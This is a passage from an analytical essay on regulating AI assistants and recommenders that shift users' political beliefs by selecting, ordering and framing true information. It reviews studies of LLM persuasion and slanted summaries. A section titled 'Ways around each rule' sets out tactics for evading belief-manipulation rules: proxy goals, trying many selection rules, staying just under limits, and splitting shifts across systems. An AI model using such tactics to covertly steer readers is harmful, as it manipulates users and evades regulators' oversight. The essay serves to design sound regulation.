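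Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, would turn this comparison into a legal requirement. A platform's filtered feed would have to stay close to the user's baseline feed, which is what they would see without filtering. The feeds count as close if they would lead people to similar decisions, a test that *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) also uses. The advantage is that neither lawmakers nor the platform decides which content is acceptable, since the baseline follows from the user's own choices. But Cen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories, and the filtered feed would have to resemble it. The proposal is also hard to extend to chat assistants, because their users don't choose accounts to follow.

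### Natural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to account for the fact that people change anyway. They call preference shifts "natural" if they would occur in an ideal case where a person has access to all content, can take all of it in, and controls how their own preferences develop. Since nobody can attend to everything, the paper approximates natural shifts by those that would occur if a recommender chose items at random, which at least removes the recommender's influence over what comes next.

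In their simulation, engagement-seeking recommenders drove users' preferences towards one region. Under random recommendations, preferences remained more spread out but drifted in the opposite direction. The effect of the engagement-seeking recommenders therefore appears smaller when measured from users' earlier preferences than when measured from where those preferences would otherwise have gone.

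To avoid giving real people random recommendations, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model on records of past use and simulate how each user would have changed. In their tests, the model's estimates were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. Real users are harder to model, and the method assumes researchers already know how people's preferences determine their choices. The paper deals with preferences, not beliefs, so applying its method to the twenty-item reader is an extension.

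A random selection depends heavily on the pool it is drawn from. In the example, all twenty items are relevant. If they were scattered among 20,000 items on every subject, a random six would include any of them less than 1% of the time. The reader would almost always stay at their earlier belief of 50%, so the baseline would be nearly the same as that belief. To prevent this, someone has to decide which items are relevant before drawing at random, and search engines and assistants exist largely to make that decision.

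Calling a shift "natural" can also involve an unstated judgement about what is good. In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what should happen if people would have become more polarised, or moved to the left or right, without the system. Under this baseline, a recommender causes a shift if it prevents the polarisation, but not if it lets it happen. In the 2022 paper, they describe natural shifts only as probably safe, and concede that penalising departures from them would also penalise harmless systems.

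### The full record

A baseline of all the evidence comes closer to what a reader wants from an answer. By this baseline, the four-to-two selection left the reader less confident than the evidence warrants, partly because six items contain less evidence than twenty, even with a similar balance.

If a rule measures only overall belief, the baseline can therefore favour an unbalanced selection over the four-to-two one. Five favourable items and one opposing item would give odds of 1.5⁴, which matches the 84% that the full record supports. The reader would reach the right overall belief but know little about the case against the policy, having seen five of the twelve favourable items and only one of the eight objections.

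The 84% figure also assumes that the items are independent. If four of the twelve favourable items are news reports of studies already on the list, each side has eight separate items and the record supports 50%. The assistant's shift then changes from −14 points to +19, provided the six items on the reader's screen are all separate. For most political questions, people also dispute the likelihood ratios, and whoever compiles the record has to decide which studies are good enough to include. A regulator that settled these details would in effect be ruling on what citizens ought to believe about the policy.

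### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney wants to avoid that kind of ruling, so instead of a formula he uses the person's own judgement under what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions if they have been given all the available information relevant to the question and enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity, for example on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusion, because researchers must be able to approximate the conditions in practice.

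On his account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people further from the beliefs they would endorse under these conditions. The test therefore uses two reference points, the earlier belief and the endorsed one. If the reader would settle on 55% after studying everything, they started 5 points away and ended 14 points away, so the assistant's answer was deceptive. If they would settle on 84%, they started 34 points away and ended 14 points away, so the answer was not deceptive. The answer is deceptive if the endorsed belief is below the midpoint between where the reader started and where they ended, which is just under 60%.

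The semi-ideal baseline also rules out some well-meant concealment. If the baseline were instead the beliefs that the evidence justifies, the standard would let an AI system hide evidence about vaccine side effects to lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney objects that the system would then promote whatever its developers or regulators considered rational. Under semi-ideal conditions, people would see the evidence on side effects and judge it for themselves.

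The main obstacle is the amount of human work required. Tarsney would have evaluators compare many people's beliefs on many questions before they use a system, after they use it, and in the closest approximation to semi-ideal conditions that the evaluators can arrange. He estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce many versions of a model. He suggests training another AI system on the results of careful human inquiry and using it to assess the rest, but any slant in that system would become part of the baseline. Even a well-funded study would have to present "all relevant information" in some order, and readers who tire halfway through may give more weight to what came first.

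### What the rule should count

Besides a baseline, a rule must also specify which shifts matter. The conspiracy dialogues are a useful test because they produced large shifts that many people welcome. In their two main experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control groups. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

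Later studies suggest that the result does not depend on anything special about talking to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues still worked when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by a separate team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are talking to an AI.

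In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to inform people lowered belief by 11.6 points, and one told to persuade them lowered it by 10.9. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so a smaller one may exist. When the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A developer could therefore remove the instruction to persuade and still break a ten-point limit on shifts from people's earlier beliefs.

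People who welcome these drops in conspiracy belief do so because they think the theories are false. Size alone does not distinguish the drops from harmful shifts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it.

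The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, and arguing for them raised it by only 4.6, partly because the model sometimes refused to promote them. With a ten-point limit, the rule would forbid the corrections but allow a system to use mostly true claims to make false theories more believable.

A rule that counted the direction of a belief shift would avoid this result, but it would need a baseline for deciding which direction is right. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so the full record shows fairly clearly which direction is right for most of them. The record doesn't settle the question for a policy with twelve items on one side and eight on the other.

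An average shift can hide large individual shifts in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant shows half its readers six items supporting a claim and the other half six items opposing it. If every reader starts at 50% confidence in the claim, and the two halves end at 92% and 8%, the average is still 50%, although every reader has moved by 42 points. Real responses also differ in direction. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* has a category for people who moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it.

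Similar averages can also come from different patterns of individual change. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced small changes. These figures compare each person's ratings before and after the conversation, so they have the weaknesses of the earlier-belief baseline. A regulator using any other baseline can still compare averages for groups, such as first-time voters or people who already oppose the policy. Those averages would reveal the assistant that divides its readers if the groups match the division.

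A shift that disappears by the next morning matters less than one that lasts until an election. When Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the 2024 study again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant change from the level right after the conversation. In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started, when people learned that the AI had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Whether the first conversation counts as raising or lowering belief therefore depends on the date of the follow-up survey. A rule should fix that date in advance and specify whether later corrections count in the system's favour.

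A limit on belief shifts set in percentage points treats readers unequally. The six items that move a reader from 50% to 69% would move a reader at 90% only to 95%, although both see the same evidence and respond to it in the same way. A limit on the change in odds would treat them alike. Tarsney suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, which gives more weight to changes near certainty.

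The number of people affected also matters, since a one-point shift among ten million readers is five hundred times as large in total as a twenty-point shift among a thousand. But belief fell by 1.4 points even in a control group that never discussed the subject. A limit strict enough for the largest systems would therefore fall within the range of ordinary changes in belief, and only a very large comparison group could show whether a system had exceeded it.

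### When everyone has been exposed

Estimating a belief shift with a comparison group requires people whom the system has not influenced. Such people become hard to find when AI selects most of what a population reads. Someone who never uses an assistant still talks to colleagues and reads articles by journalists who do.

Twitter's experiment had this problem even though its control group had never seen a ranked feed. These users still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share. Huszár and colleagues expect this made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the ranking's effect. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment changed the system it was measuring.

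Suppose an assistant raises its users' belief in a claim from 50% to 69%, and non-users' belief rises to 62% because of what the users tell them. A comparison of the two groups shows a shift of 7 points, although the users moved by 19. As conversations and news coverage bring the groups closer together, the measured shift approaches zero, so the assistant could pass the test even as its influence on the population grows.

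*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable (2026)* simulates a population of 200 human-like agents who discuss a topic for 50 rounds with 80 AI agents that argue against the initial majority. Opinion moved towards the AI agents' side on all four topics. The effect was largest on capitalism, where opposition grew almost entirely because supporters switched sides, and much weaker on feminism, where the initial consensus was strong. Simulated agents may be easier to persuade than people, but researchers can run the same population again without the AI agents to get a baseline, which is impossible with a real country.

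Comparing assistants with one another does not reveal an influence they all share. If five assistants each bring readers to 69%, none of them causes a shift relative to the other four. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that millions of people now rely on a few language models, which could spread the same beliefs from their training data.

One proposed answer is to build separate populations. The research platform *Yourfeed* (2022) could assign participants to one of ten "worlds", each with its own feed. What people share in one world does not reach the others through the platform, so the comparison group is less contaminated. But participants still read and talk about the news elsewhere. And because people within a world influence each other, ten worlds provide closer to ten independent observations than to thousands.

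Another answer is to calculate the missing baseline. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates what users would have seen in a chronological feed, without needing data from anyone who used one. Its data do not record who follows whom, so it assumes that users follow the accounts whose posts they recently engaged with. But the platform was already selecting posts when that engagement took place. If its ranking introduced a user to a partisan account and the user engaged with a post from it, the estimate treats that account as part of the user's chronological feed.

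Using the full record or semi-ideal conditions as a baseline does not require an unexposed group, because researchers can give anyone the evidence and time to think. But if AI systems influence which studies journalists cover and which arguments people bother to write down, the record will reflect that influence. The people who study the record also bring beliefs the systems helped form, including beliefs about which sources to trust. A regulator could keep a copy of the record from before an assistant's release, but the copy would not cover later events.

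The most practical baseline may be a reference assistant that a regulator specifies, such as one that shows a random selection of relevant items. Some people would get the reference version and others the company's own, so nobody would have to go without AI. The rule would limit the difference between the two groups' beliefs. To keep the groups from influencing each other, the regulator could assign versions to whole towns, but it would need enough towns to distinguish the assistant's effect from ordinary local differences.

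## Steering by selecting true information, and which rule it evades

Without writing a false sentence, a deployer who wants readers to support a policy can leave out awkward facts, put helpful ones first, give them more room or describe them more warmly. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present-tense statement was true, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

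Paltering differs from a lie of omission, in which someone stays silent and lets a mistaken belief stand. Rogers and colleagues imagine a recruiter who has interviewed ten people and found only one, Claire, good enough for the job. The recruiter lies by omission if he or she says nothing when Claire remarks that there must be many other qualified candidates. Telling her instead that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews would be paltering. Paltering can create a mistaken belief, whereas omission works only on people who already hold one or fail to ask. The assistant with twenty items does both, since it shows six true items and says nothing about the other fourteen.

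In experiments on negotiation, Rogers and colleagues found that people preferred paltering (misleading with true statements) to outright lying and got similar deals from it. The palterers defended themselves by pointing out that they had told the truth. Once the people they misled learned the facts, they judged paltering about as harshly as lying. They judged it more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question, and most people use chat assistants by asking direct questions. Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper, has faced allegations of data fraud over other papers. Three of her four co-authors report on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of this paper's data, that she helped collect data for only one of its eight studies, a pilot. The fourth does not know.

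The order of true statements can mislead readers even when nothing is left out. Phan and colleagues point out that a report saying a speech contained controversial claims but was well received leaves a different impression from one that makes the same two points in reverse order. Leaving out context can also mislead. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, analyses a post that gave accurate US poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies but said too little about the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, so readers were likely to credit one president and blame the other for changes that had other causes.

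Yi measures misleadingness by the gap between what a message leads readers to conclude and what the evidence supports. This effect-based measure uses the full record as its baseline. Yi also tested whether five recent AI models could analyse such messages when given the claim and a little context. The models could often infer what readers would conclude, but had much more trouble identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out.

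### Readers who overlook what is missing

Selection would do less damage if readers corrected for it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do so when they know exactly how the selection works. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three, and withheld the rest.

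Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that each missing number was 50, 70 or 90, an average of 70. A control group received the same information without having to infer it, because the screen showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number.

In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130, but counting the two missing numbers as 70 each lowers the average to 110. The control group's mean answer was 109.8, and the other group's was 119.4. The 119.4 mean combines answers from two very different kinds of people. About 60% of participants usually either gave the correct answer or answered as if the missing numbers did not exist.

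Seeing the true average after each round did not reduce the error. An on-screen hint to remember the unseen numbers cut it by about half, which suggests that many participants had not thought of them. The error also grew when Enke made the visible numbers more complicated, even though the missing ones were just as easy to infer. Evidence about a real policy is more complicated than any of these tasks, and readers seldom know the selection rule.

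In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied the same problem with a human sender who could choose what to disclose. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The two studies had different results on whether feedback helps, but this matters little for AI assistants because nobody normally shows a reader the fourteen missing items afterwards.

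Suppose the assistant now shows six favourable items and no opposing ones. A naive reader, who starts at 50% and assumes the six items are all the evidence, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each one. This gives odds of about 11.4 to 1, or a belief of 92%.

A reader who knows that the assistant always looks for six favourable items learns only that at least six exist. Suppose each of the twenty items has a 60% chance of being favourable if the policy works and a 40% chance if it does not, giving the likelihood ratio of 1.5. At least six items will then be favourable 99.8% of the time if the policy works and 87% of the time if it does not, so this reader should move only from 50% to 53%.

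The full record, with twelve items in favour and eight against, supports a belief of 84%. Naive readers end 8 points above that and suspicious readers 31 points below it. If the rule required readers to end within ten points of 84%, the assistant would pass with naive readers and fail with suspicious ones. If it instead required them to end within ten points of their earlier belief, the results would be reversed.

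The naive reader's belief came close to what the record supports by luck. If eight items favoured the policy and twelve opposed it, the record would support 16%, but the same selection method would still lead the naive reader to 92%. A rule should therefore require testing a system on many questions, including some where the evidence goes against the deployer.

### An audience that knows about the selection

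An audience can be steered even when it knows exactly how the information was selected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

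Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| Investigation points to | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
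|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convicts |
| Innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquits |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. Her average belief has not moved:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

New information may raise or lower any rational audience's belief, but the average of the possible resulting beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction rationality imposes, so a sender can aim for any spread of beliefs with that average.

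The prosecutor gains because the verdict depends on a threshold. Making the judge more than 50% sure of guilt doesn't help the prosecutor further, and a judge who is sure of innocence is no worse for the prosecutor than one who merely doubts guilt. If the prosecutor's payoff rose in proportion to belief, as a charity's might if donors gave more when they were more convinced, spreading beliefs out in this way would gain nothing. Votes, purchases and signatures are more like verdicts in that they depend on a threshold.

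The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants if she had acquitted everyone. After the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70.

An effect-based rule that measured only the average shift from the judge's earlier belief would show no effect here. A rule that counted decisions would show 60 convictions instead of the 30 expected with full information. A rule that measured distance from full information would also show an effect. With all the facts, the judge would put the probability of guilt at either 0% or 100% in each case. Instead, she is off by 50 points in 60 cases, which averages to 30 points over all 100.

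The comparison must be with full information or some neutral investigation. With no investigation, the judge would be off by 70 points on each guilty defendant and 30 points on each innocent one, an average of 42. The prosecutor's investigation reduces this to 30, so a rule that required only that people end up better informed than before would permit it.

The zero average shift also depends on pooling innocent and guilty defendants. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt ends at 50% three times in seven and at 0% otherwise, for an average of 21%. When the defendant is guilty, it always ends at 50%. An auditor who examined the two groups separately would see a shift in each, because the shifts cancel only when the groups are combined. A regulator that averaged an assistant's effects over a hundred policies could similarly miss shifts on individual policies that cancel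 in the average.

The prosecutor cannot suppress a result, but an assistant can leave out anything it finds when it answers readers. The example therefore fits best when a deployer publishes a selection rule and follows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply their model to a lobbying group that decides which studies to fund. Those decisions slant the evidence before anyone selects from it, so a baseline of all the evidence would be slanted too.

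### What language models do with a fixed set of facts

Unlike the prosecutor, who calculates the best strategy, language models slant true material without anyone having planned how. The table gives the results of JANUS, in which Giannouris and colleagues compared summaries written for an institutional goal with neutral ones from the same 12 model configurations. Zero means no change, and positive numbers favour the goal. Each row has its own scale, so values can't be compared across rows.

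| Feature | What the score compares | Mean change | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis | Share of the text given to favourable facts, minus share given to adverse facts | 0.056 | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Order | Share of fact pairs in which the favourable fact comes first | 0.106 | 0.035 to 0.171 |
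| Framing | Wording of each fact, from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it) | 0.202 | 0.146 to 0.305 |

Leaving out one of the three adverse facts would add 0.33 to the selection score, so even the highest score, from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to about one missing fact in every eleven summaries. The order of the facts changed by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 12 configurations, and the framing did so in all 12. One summary of an insurance plan described the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net", because the plan did pay for listed emergencies.

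Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more neutral. The subject of the scenario made more difference, with distortion strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal subjects prompt a more cautious style.

Goals that asked for deception, illegal conduct or direct harm were also excluded. An investigator who read the instruction to increase enrolment in the insurance plan would find no mention of beliefs.

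The researchers told two of the models, which still had the institutional goal, to keep every fact and not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The framing change fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in one and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. A regulator could require deployers to include such an instruction and could easily check for it, but some of the slant would remain.

### Ways around each rule

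The simplest way to evade an intent-based rule is to give the system an ordinary business goal that does not mention beliefs, such as "increase enrolment" or "keep readers engaged". Changing what people believe may be the easiest way to achieve that goal. A belief change that serves as a means still counts as intended, so the system may well be breaking the rule. But this will not be evident from the deployer's instructions, so an investigator has to show from the system's workings or behaviour that it changed beliefs to achieve its goal.

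A stricter rule could forbid any goal that gives a system an instrumental control incentive over people's political beliefs, whether or not the system acts on that incentive. This would remove the need to prove intent, but it would also prohibit many harmless systems, because any news service scored on readership could gain from changing what its readers believe.

A deployer can also disguise its steering by using a selection rule that doesn't mention which side an item supports, such as "newest first", "shortest first" or "most cited first". The ministry can try several such rules and keep the one whose results it likes. Suppose each rule picks six of the twenty items independently of which side they favour. Any one rule then has a 19% chance of picking at least five favourable items. If the ministry tries ten unrelated rules, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. Real rules would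 overlap, so the true chance would be lower.

The intent-based draft covers this ministry, but a violation is hard to prove because the ministry can truthfully say its assistant sorts by date. The rule could require deployers to choose a selection method before they see what it selects, and to keep a record of the methods they tried and dropped. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason.

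Neither excuse works against an effect-based rule, because five favourable items and one opposing item move a naive reader's belief from 50% to 84% whether the assistant sorted by date or by loyalty to the ministry. A deployer can evade this kind of rule only by influencing how the effect is measured.

An assistant could stay just below the limit, for example by moving every reader nine points when the rule allows ten. This could be enough to win a vote, since people who were 45% confident in the policy would now be at 54%. The rule could also limit the share of readers whom the system moves across the midpoint, as well as the average shift. That would also catch the prosecutor, who moves the judge from 30% to 50% in most cases without changing the judge's average belief.

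Another approach is to divide the shift among several systems. One favourable item moves a reader from 50% to 60%, which is within the ten-point limit. If six assistants each add one different item, the reader goes to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and then 92%. No step exceeds the limit, but the reader ends up where one assistant with six favourable items would have left them. Limiting the combined effect of all of a company's systems would stop a single company from doing this, but not six companies whose assistants happen to lean the same way.

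A deployer that can choose its baseline has an even easier method. It can compare each release of its assistant with the previous one and take the same six steps one release at a time, or it can compare its assistant with a rival that is already slanted. A regulator could prevent both by choosing the baseline and updating it only for new evidence.

A deployer can evade an intent-based rule by rewriting its goal as "increase enrolment", and readers' beliefs can still move as far as before. To evade an effect-based rule, it has to stay below the limit, which means giving up part of the shift. An effect-based rule is therefore harder to evade when the steering consists of selecting true items, provided that the regulator sets the baseline and adds up shifts over time, and that the assistant treats auditors and ordinary readers alike. However, an effect-based rule permits a company to tune its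 assistant to stop at nine points. An intent-based rule covers this case, because the company is plainly aiming at its readers' beliefs.

### Judging the output itself

A third kind of rule would require the system's answers to treat opposing sides alike, without examining the system's reasons or the reader's beliefs. The matched requests that Phan and colleagues use are one way to check this.

Their test uses 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Combining these with four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) and five phrasings of the request gives 1,000 pairs of answers. A second model scores each pair for even-handed rhetoric and each answer for helpfulness.

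The helpfulness score is needed because a model could treat both sides alike by hedging every answer or refusing every request, which would be of no use to anyone. A model that eagerly did whatever users asked would be helpful to both sides but might use different rhetorical tricks for each.

The researchers also trained a model to do better, using about 1,000 prompts. Half were requests to praise or criticise something on one side of politics, and the model was rewarded for answering them fully. The other half were neutral, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each neutral prompt, the researchers had prepared one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The reward was highest when the model's answer was informative and fell midway between the two.

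Training raised the scores of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9% to 61.5% for even-handed rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness. The best commercial model scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a different test of even-handedness, written by other researchers, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone helped less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions Anthropic publishes for it, its rhetoric score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

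A rule based on such tests requires no access to the model's workings and no human participants, and it covers the changes in order and wording that Giannouris and colleagues observed. It also works against proxy goals, because it doesn't depend on what the deployer told the system to do. For example, an inspector could give the ministry's assistant the same twenty items twice, describing the policy once as the government's and once as the opposition's. If the assistant picked different items, the policy's sponsor would be affecting the selection.

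But equal treatment of the two sides can misrepresent the evidence. Showing three items for the policy and three against would leave the reader in the twenty-item example at 50%, although the full record supports 84%. Phan and colleagues list false balance, which means giving unequal arguments equal weight, among their 38 manipulation techniques.

Some steering also treats left and right alike, so it could pass a test of even-handedness. One example is an assistant that alarms people about whatever they ask because alarmed people keep reading. Another is the assistant that sorts by date, which would pick the same six items whichever party proposed the policy, even if the ministry had chosen that method because it happened to favour this policy.

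### Who decides what counts as balanced

In the work of Phan and colleagues, the researchers, Wikipedia's editors and a language model each made part of the decision. The researchers chose the 50 pairs, all from American and Western politics. Gun control and Second Amendment rights are clearly two sides of one dispute. The pairing is less obvious for systemic racism and rugged individualism, empathy and logic, or the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which its editors maintain, and a language model kept those with a clear division between left and right.

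Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring during training and wrote the slanted answers that defined the midpoint. If its right-wing answers were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would be too far right, and the trained model would learn that position as neutral. The researchers acknowledge this risk and checked four models before choosing one to write the answers. GPT-5.5's left and right versions were too similar to be useful in 55% of cases.

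The final scores also depended on the judge. The trained model scored 61.5% for even-handed rhetoric with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it ranked first under all four judges tested. A regulator could therefore put some trust in a ranking of models, but if the pass mark were 50%, the same model would pass or fail depending on the judge.

Training for balance can also move a model's own positions. When the researchers asked the trained model to choose between pairs of US policy proposals, its choices were closer to the political centre than before. They caution that the midpoint on an issue may not be what most people would agree on. They suggest aiming instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and make recommendations. They cite a method that simulates such an assembly with language models, but a legal rule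 that used it would again leave the decision to AI systems.

An assembly of real people could decide which subjects are counterparts and how closely an answer should follow the weight of the evidence. For the ministry's policy, the assembly would have to choose between showing three items on each side, to give both an equal hearing, and showing four for the side the record favors and two for the other.

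## Belief shifts that nobody aimed at

An assistant that sorts by length or date can change its readers' minds without anyone planning it. The two draft rules treat such a case differently. In the table, the reader's belief starts at 50%, and the effect-based rule allows a shift of up to ten points from that baseline.

| Case | What the twenty-item assistant does | Intent-based rule | Effect-based rule |
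|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and shift | Picks six items to win the reader over, and the reader ends at 69% | Forbids | Forbids |
| Aim without shift | Picks the same six items for an expert, who stays at 50% | Forbids | Allows |
| Shift without aim | Picks the six shortest items, which happen to favour the policy, and the reader ends at 69% | Allows | Forbids |
| Neither | Picks the six shortest items, which happen to be three on each side, and the reader stays at 50% | Allows | Allows |

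Every row contains a verdict that can seem wrong. In the first, both rules forbid a tutor from correcting a student's mistake. In the second, the effect-based rule permits an assistant's failed attempt to steer an expert, though the assistant may succeed with the next reader.

In the third row, the intent-based rule allows a selection that leaves readers with the same beliefs a propagandist would have given them. But the effect-based rule also forbids some shifts that should happen. If a feed lists local news in order of publication and a reader learns that a bridge has closed, their belief that it is open should fall by far more than ten points. Even the last row is doubtful, because the full record supports 84%.

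Researchers have tried to address the case in the third row during training, either by removing a system's incentive to change people or by penalising the change.

### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train a system as if its actions could not affect a delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs. Let a be the system's action, Z(a) the delicate state that results from it, and U the score. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest value of

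E[U(a, Z(a))]

The path-specific objective replaces the delicate state with the one that would have followed from a default action, ā:

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The system gets credit for everything it achieves except effects on its score that come through the delicate state, so it has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

In the earlier scoring example, the persuasive six items earned 6 points for the reader's opinion and 2 for readability, and a random six earned 3 and 2. Suppose a clearer selection would earn 2 for opinion and 4 for readability. Under ordinary training, the persuasive six score higher than the clearer selection, by 8 points to 6. If the default action is to show the random six, every selection gets the random six's 3 points for opinion, so the clearer selection beats the persuasive six by 7 points to 5.

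Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that scores points for reaching an ice cream. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives and it earns 1 point. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points but clears the path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, in which case the short path leads nowhere, so it takes the long one. It also responds to changes it did not try to cause. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

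A designer could get the same behaviour here by deducting 11 points for barging. The path-specific objective is meant for cases such as political beliefs, where nobody can easily write such a penalty.

Designers choose the default action, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what would follow from it. Designers can simulate a trusted way of choosing, assume a rule for how the delicate state changes by itself, or freeze the state at its current value. The estimate must not depend on what the system does, because that dependence would bring the incentive back.

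The baseline in an effect-based rule determines how much influence counts as too much, while the default action in an intent-based rule determines which beliefs the system plans for. Suppose an assistant is scored on reader satisfaction, and its designers simulate a default in which readers come to support a policy. The assistant would then pick items that supporters enjoy, so its selection would be slanted even though it had no incentive to create supporters.

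In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe such methods as hiding an incentive, because the system learns from a deliberately inaccurate model of cause and effect. Changing the reader's opinion would still raise the real score, but the training never counts that gain.

### Why side effects on beliefs may not be harmless

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

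All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it kept showing users the same topics.

An older method had a similar problem. It moved recommenders to different groups of users at every step, so that the recommenders would gain less from the changes they caused. Drift was lower at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but it ended up higher because the method also made them more accurate.

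Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its remaining influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. This argument is weaker when one assistant chooses most of what a person reads, or when several assistants lean the same way. Enke's participants also made large errors because they overlooked missing numbers, and a reader can overlook missing evidence whatever the reason it was left out. Farquhar and colleagues describe another way beliefs can fail to stay stable. If the articles that most interest a person also happen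 to radicalise them, a recommender that looks only for interesting articles will radicalise that person.

Other simulations produce unplanned shifts. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats its users' preferences as fixed, although each recommendation shifts them towards the recommended item. The more the recommender relied on existing data about users instead of trying new recommendations, the more it could polarise them.

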